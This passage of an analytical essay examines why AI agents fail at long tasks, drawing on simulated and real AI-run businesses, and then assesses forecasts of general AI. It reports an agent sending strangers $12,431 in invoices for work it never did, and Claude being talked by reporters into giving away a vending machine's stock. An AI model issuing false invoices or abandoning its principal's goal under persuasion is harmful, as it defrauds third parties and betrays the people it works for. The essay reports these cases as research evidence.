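All three studies used small or already old models, so the lengths at which those models broke down are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. But newer models still fail in similar ways. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it solved tasks that no public model had managed, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

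### Long games and simulated shops

Pokémon games were an early public test of AI agents on long tasks. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, using a harness that supplied information about the map, and GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game by the summer of 2026. The games take thousands of actions, but a player who loses a battle can try again, and the internet is full of guides. Finishing one is therefore better evidence that an agent can keep going than that it can work out a long plan of its own.

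Lapses do more damage when an agent is running a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but there are a great many of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered.

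Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when the models failed and when their context windows, the amount of text they can consider at once, filled up. This suggests that many of the failures were lapses of persistence rather than a result of running out of memory, although a model can also overlook information that is still in its context window.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder successor, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers. The simulation is easy to repeat, but a model may realise that it isn't real, so Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses.

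A Gemini agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm from April. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona hired staff, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, then spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget while taking only $5,700 in sales. It bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It ordered too much bread on some days and too late to get any on others. An employee of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. If so, the ordering mistakes were a failure of memory, but nobody restored the missing records to see whether the ordering improved.

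Customers can also persuade an agent to abandon its goal. Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine that Andon Labs set up in the offices of The Wall Street Journal. Reporters talked Claude into giving away the entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claude presumably still had its instructions to make money but followed the latest persuasive message.

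### Agents that sleep and agents that keep searching

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a small phone app, a computer and 24 hours to make the business grow. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent persisted, using its tools 1,129 times, but the number of users rose only from 61 to 66 and the app earned nothing. The agent made some good changes to the code, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

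The company then gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), none earned anything. One model sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the company cancelled them. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the time, and Muse slept for over 40 hours straight.

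An agent that sleeps may have given up on its goal, or it may be waiting sensibly, like a business owner who has sent out offers and needs replies. Its behavior alone doesn't show which. Researchers could tell the difference with the Sokoban agent that paced in circles because they could read its plan and see the plan improve during the delay. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the sleeping agents, so their 40 hours of sleep is only suggestive evidence of poor persistence.

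### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the latest trial, Andon Labs let three models each start five businesses of their own choosing, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The businesses opened on 30 November. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the businesses could advertise but not approach strangers directly, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

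| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers, and it asked for human help 21 times although none was available. Fable found demand for energy-code reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. The business with the smallest loss, $18, sold nothing, and the one with the largest, $503, made two sales.

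The time limit makes these losses hard to interpret. A new business normally spends money on advertising before it has regular customers, so a patient owner would probably also have lost money by the 77th hour. Measuring profit that early favours an agent that does nothing over one that invests. Andon Labs also didn't test people under the same conditions, and some of them might have done no better. The comparison with typical sales rates is more informative, and it suggests that the agents were weak at marketing rather than that they forgot what they were doing.

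### Saying that one would wait

Researchers have also measured patience in language models the way psychologists measure it in adults, by asking the models whether they prefer a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. Someone who is equally happy with $100 now and $125 in a year has a yearly discount factor of 100/125, or 0.8, which means that a year's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Both models were less patient than people, and GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward almost regardless of the amounts. Both were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers often use the present tense to talk about the future. An agent with a fixed discount factor would give the same answer in every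 language, so the models' answers probably reflect patterns in their training text.

These models are now very old, but the method would have the same problem with newer ones. The test ends after one answer, so the model never receives the money, has to wait, or faces temptation along the way. Persistence, by contrast, requires making the same choice hundreds of times while other things compete for attention.

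An AI agent can state a sensible long-term goal and still fail to act on it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran Anthropic's first office shop for about a month in 2025 and gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed that the discounts made little sense and announced a plan to end them. Within days, it was offering them again to customers who asked, despite its stated preference for the shop's long-term profit.

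An agent can also keep working for weeks even if its model is impatient and chooses $100 today over $150 next month. The harness can restart the model whenever it stops and show it the goal each time, so the agent's persistence depends on the whole system, not just the model.

### Telling the failures apart

Final scores cannot distinguish failures of memory, planning and persistence, because a forgotten order, a bad pricing plan and a long sleep all reduce profit. Time horizons have the same limitation. Reading the record of a run gives some clues, but HORIZON's experts often disagreed about the records they read.

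Repairing one part of a system shows more clearly why it fails. Better memory removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures in ARC-AGI-3, so those were mostly failures of memory. Forcing the right first choice rescued Llama's search for answers, so Llama's failures there were failures of planning. No experiment has yet isolated persistence in a long task this way. It would have to start with an agent that has a good plan and a complete record, then measure how often the agent departs from the plan for no good reason and whether a simple reminder of the goal brings it back.

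Real businesses are poorly suited to such an experiment because nobody can run the same week twice. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes Andon Labs' workaround, a "digital clone" that copies a real business into a simulation at a chosen moment. Researchers could use one to return Mona to the day before it bought the gloves, give it back the list of everything it had already ordered, and see what it bought.

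## What the evidence implies for forecasts of general AI

Nobody has yet isolated what gives out when an agent fails at a long task, but forecasters still have to put dates on general AI. Those who base the date on planning and patience rely on at least one of these claims:

- General AI needs planning and patience.
- A machine with planning and patience would be general AI, or close to it.
- A machine has to learn planning and patience from scratch.

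General AI almost certainly needs planning and patience, since most intellectual work does. But a machine could have both and still lack much else. AlphaZero, for example, plans very well but can only play a board game. The claim that a machine must learn these abilities from scratch is the hardest to defend, because planning learned from human text is just as useful unless, as Sutton believes, the text leaves out something essential.

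### Montezuma's Revenge as a milestone

The simplest way to forecast general AI is to choose tasks that seem to require it and predict when a machine will do them. The best-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. To count, a single unified system must:

- consistently pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
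- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

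The game is the part of the criterion that tests exploration and delayed reward. The 100 hours allowed equal 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. GowU, which has the highest scores in this game, needed over 700 times as many. It was built to score high rather than to use few frames, but systems that start from random weights still seem far from meeting the criterion.

A language model could meet the Montezuma's Revenge criterion by using written guides, since its training data may include a description of every room. The criteria limit the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of guides to the game. General models can already finish long games in the time allowed. Anthropic's Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play in June, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra's blog. But Pokémon has no time limit on moves, while Montezuma's Revenge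 requires well-timed jumps. A model that takes several seconds to choose each move could play only if someone paused the game, and it is debatable whether that counts as using the standard controls.

Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reports that the predicted date shifted about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and July 2023. It has since shifted later.

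| When people made the forecast | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | 1.7 years |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |

Metaculus still listed the question as open in June 2026, with half of the forecasts between November 2026 and March 2032. In the three years to June 2026, the predicted date moved almost three years later, although models improved greatly. This is probably because the forecasters were predicting when someone would satisfy this exact list of requirements. A company gains little by entering its best model in an old chatbot contest or documenting 100 hours of play on an Atari game.

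Forecasters may not have seen Montezuma's Revenge as much of an obstacle for AI. In Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a group of 61 forecasters once gave a median date of January 2026 for AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes. This milestone could overstate or understate progress toward general AI, because a model could explore all 24 rooms by following a guide it had read, and a model that explores well might never be tested on the game.

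### The price of waiting for feedback

Compute models are used to estimate what it would cost to train the ability. In the most influential one, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and when a developer could afford that much computation.

Her model represents patience as the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to its network has made it better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for running a company. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do.

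In Cotra's model, the number of arithmetic operations needed for training is

F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of adjustable parameters. Because H multiplies the other terms, lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour means training takes 3,600 times as much computation.

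Her worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a one-hour horizon, 10¹¹ operations a second and about 3 billion parameters, which gives

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

At 2020 prices, that would have cost about $200 million. With a one-second horizon, it would have cost about $60,000.

Cotra's central values for transformative AI were 10¹⁶ operations a second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A longer horizon raises the computation required to levels that developers can reach only after years of further growth. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra's assumptions implied effective computation, which counts both bigger computers and more efficient methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. The table uses both rates to convert each horizon into a delay.

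| Horizon | Operations needed | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10³⁰ | – | – |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10³⁴ | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 13.5 years | 7.3 years |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon assumes that transformative AI must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The usual training algorithms are much less efficient and have not been improving quickly, so training would have to produce a network with its own, better way of learning. Evolution produced animals that learn efficiently, but selection acted over whole generations, which lasted months or years. A developer might need equally long trials to tell which of two networks learns better.

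She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be short. A person who knows what pays off later can approve good steps at once, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can imitate experts, or build a long decision from short steps of reasoning. And the part of a task that requires patience may be simple. Suppose an agent with a complicated body earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is difficult but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" takes few examples to learn. If the agent needs N examples with a one-step horizon and M with a 10,000-step horizon, the average horizon is roughly

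(N + 10,000M) / (N + M)

With a million short examples and ten long ones, the average is only 1.1 steps.

Developers have since adopted most of these shortcuts. Language models learn by imitating human text, people's ratings guide their later training, and reasoning models work in short written steps. GPT-6 Astra now learns ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few moves as people. Unless its training included a lot of practice on similar games, it acquired a modest version of the skill in Cotra's example without the special training she described. The assumption that long tasks require equally long feedback therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020. It may still hold for work such as running a company, where agents do badly and nobody can reliably judge each step.

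A model trained on quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks, so METR's finding that models can now do tasks that take hours does not rule out the one-second horizon, contrary to what Astral Codex Ten concludes. The article is more convincing on why Cotra's original date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. When John Crox put updated growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

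By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. In August 2026 she checked the predictions she had made in January and found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that nothing so far had ruled out an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, before the end of the year.

### Extending the line of task lengths

Trend models start from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A forecaster has to decide how fast this length doubles and how long it must become for AI to count as general. The second decision is harder because people have no comparable limit. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, and that people handle a 20-year project as a series of shorter ones.

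METR chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as its threshold for economically transformative AI. An AI that outperformed most experts given a month could write large applications or start companies, and a new employee takes roughly a month to become useful. In 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months over the long run, a trend that would reach the threshold in 2030. The faster growth in the latest data would reach it in 2027.

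A similar calculation can start from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. The table compares the recent doubling time with the older one. For 80% reliability, the table starts from ten hours, the value METR's formula gives if β is 1.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
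|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% reliability | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year, 50% reliability | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| One working year, 80% reliability | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

Even a large error in the threshold shifts these dates by only a few years. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the horizon an AI would need to match the best programmers, his range extended to 1,200 years, because he doubted that METR's tasks were a good guide to real work. Going from one year to 1,200 takes about ten more doublings, or about three years at the recent rate. A slowdown in the trend would matter much more, and the trend line can't be used to predict one because it doesn't explain why the horizon grows.

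The growth could also speed up. People need many new skills to progress from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, but perhaps few to progress from year-long projects to century-long ones, because by then they know how to divide up a project, keep records and recover from setbacks. An AI that learned these general skills might suddenly be able to handle projects of almost any length.

Cotra compared many large software projects to "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. No single agent would need to keep to a goal for months, because the team's records would preserve it. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, and team members still benefit from understanding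 the whole project.

Even the forecasters who relied most on the trend now have reservations. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In August, the same forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon was long enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagreed sharply about whether growth would accelerate.

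Their preferred replacement measures how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed would mean a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study had found a speed-up as low as 1.04-fold, while Anthropic's employees reported 4-fold on average. The same formula gives spring 2030 for the first and autumn 2027 for the second. Using all their methods together, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

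Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast dates forward again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concluded that in 2027 a company would probably prefer AI systems doing research without humans to the best human team working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

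Even in their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario. Such large revisions may be a reasonable response to surprising news, but they also show how much one estimate about one company can change a forecast date.

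Forecasters who measure the speed of research instead of task length don't need to know how much planning or patience the work requires. But they may not notice a missing ability until late, because AI could speed up research greatly by writing code and running experiments while people still chose which experiments were worth running.

### What AlphaStar seemed to lack

Other forecasters look at how a machine plays a game and infer what it cannot do. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and command armies while most of the map is hidden. A post titled *AlphaStar*, published that year on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was impressive progress for reinforcement learning but not for general AI.

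According to the post, AlphaStar controlled its units superbly but barely reacted to its opponent's strategy. It did not seem to reason about which replies a move would allow. DeepMind had trained many agents against one another, and agents with better strategies replaced those with worse ones, so the survivors could play well without working out why their strategies worked. To cover as many strategies as people consider, this process might need more computation than DeepMind could afford.

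In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own new units by surrounding them with factories. It could have lifted the buildings out of the way, but it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units got out. The agents that played Zerg, one of the game's three sides, always attacked early, so the other agents never practised against a Zerg player who prepared for a long game. The post concluded that known reinforcement learning designs could never produce genuine causal reasoning, and called this "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI".

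Readers replied that causal reasoning is a kind of computation, which training could find if the network were large enough. They pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network played well without search, even in positions it had never encountered. DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban, has since learned to form and revise plans through ordinary reinforcement learning, which supports their argument and suggests that "never" was too strong. The objection about the resources required is stronger, because StarCraft has vastly more possible situations than Sokoban.

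The author later conceded that an improved AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five, although it still placed buildings badly and adapted poorly late in the game. A machine can therefore beat a champion despite a serious gap in its reasoning, so a win is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

The argument works as a forecast only if general AI requires causal reasoning, AlphaStar lacked it, and no method then in sight would supply it. The first premise is plausible, and the games support the second. Later evidence counts most against the third. Astra wrote programs to predict how guards and patrols would move in an ARC-AGI-3 maze, and it learned to do so through training on human text followed by reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's failures also provide little evidence about learning from scratch, because it began by imitating 971,000 human games.

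### Whether current methods are enough

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before most of the progress in long tasks and unfamiliar games.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that training on text, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better harnesses would all keep producing gains until 2028, and so far they have.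 This record is a reason to give the survey less weight, but it does not refute the survey, because researchers can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that the method will eventually stall.

Some people in the industry think the gap to general AI has almost closed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation can't fully explain them, since Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness. But the benchmark's games last minutes, and whether Brockman is right depends on how well the same abilities work over months.

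People who think general AI requires a new method often say that current methods fall short on continual learning, data efficiency, reliability and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks at several levels. Their case on planning has weakened, because models now complete software tasks that take a person a week. Continual learning is more likely to require a new method. Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game by taking notes, and its weights did not change. Notes may be enough for a project but not for years of experience in a profession, and nobody has tested an agent for that long. If Sutton is right that notes are not enough, we cannot use trends in task length to predict when general AI will come.

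Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues also expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do, so even general AI might change most work slowly.

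Cotra's idea of a horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a learner has improved, suggests why such a gap might exist. A proof checker shows at once whether an attempt has succeeded. The value of a research paper may become clear only after years, and early opinions of it are unreliable, so the horizon is much longer. Progress in 2026 showed a similar pattern. By August, AI was well ahead of Cotra's predictions for the year in mathematics, but it was still very far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she blamed on poor reliability and judgement.

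The gap could still be temporary, since people can train models on human judgements of open-ended work as well as on checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If the reviewers keep rejecting the papers while AI continues to prove theorems, the forecasts based on coding speed will probably prove too early.
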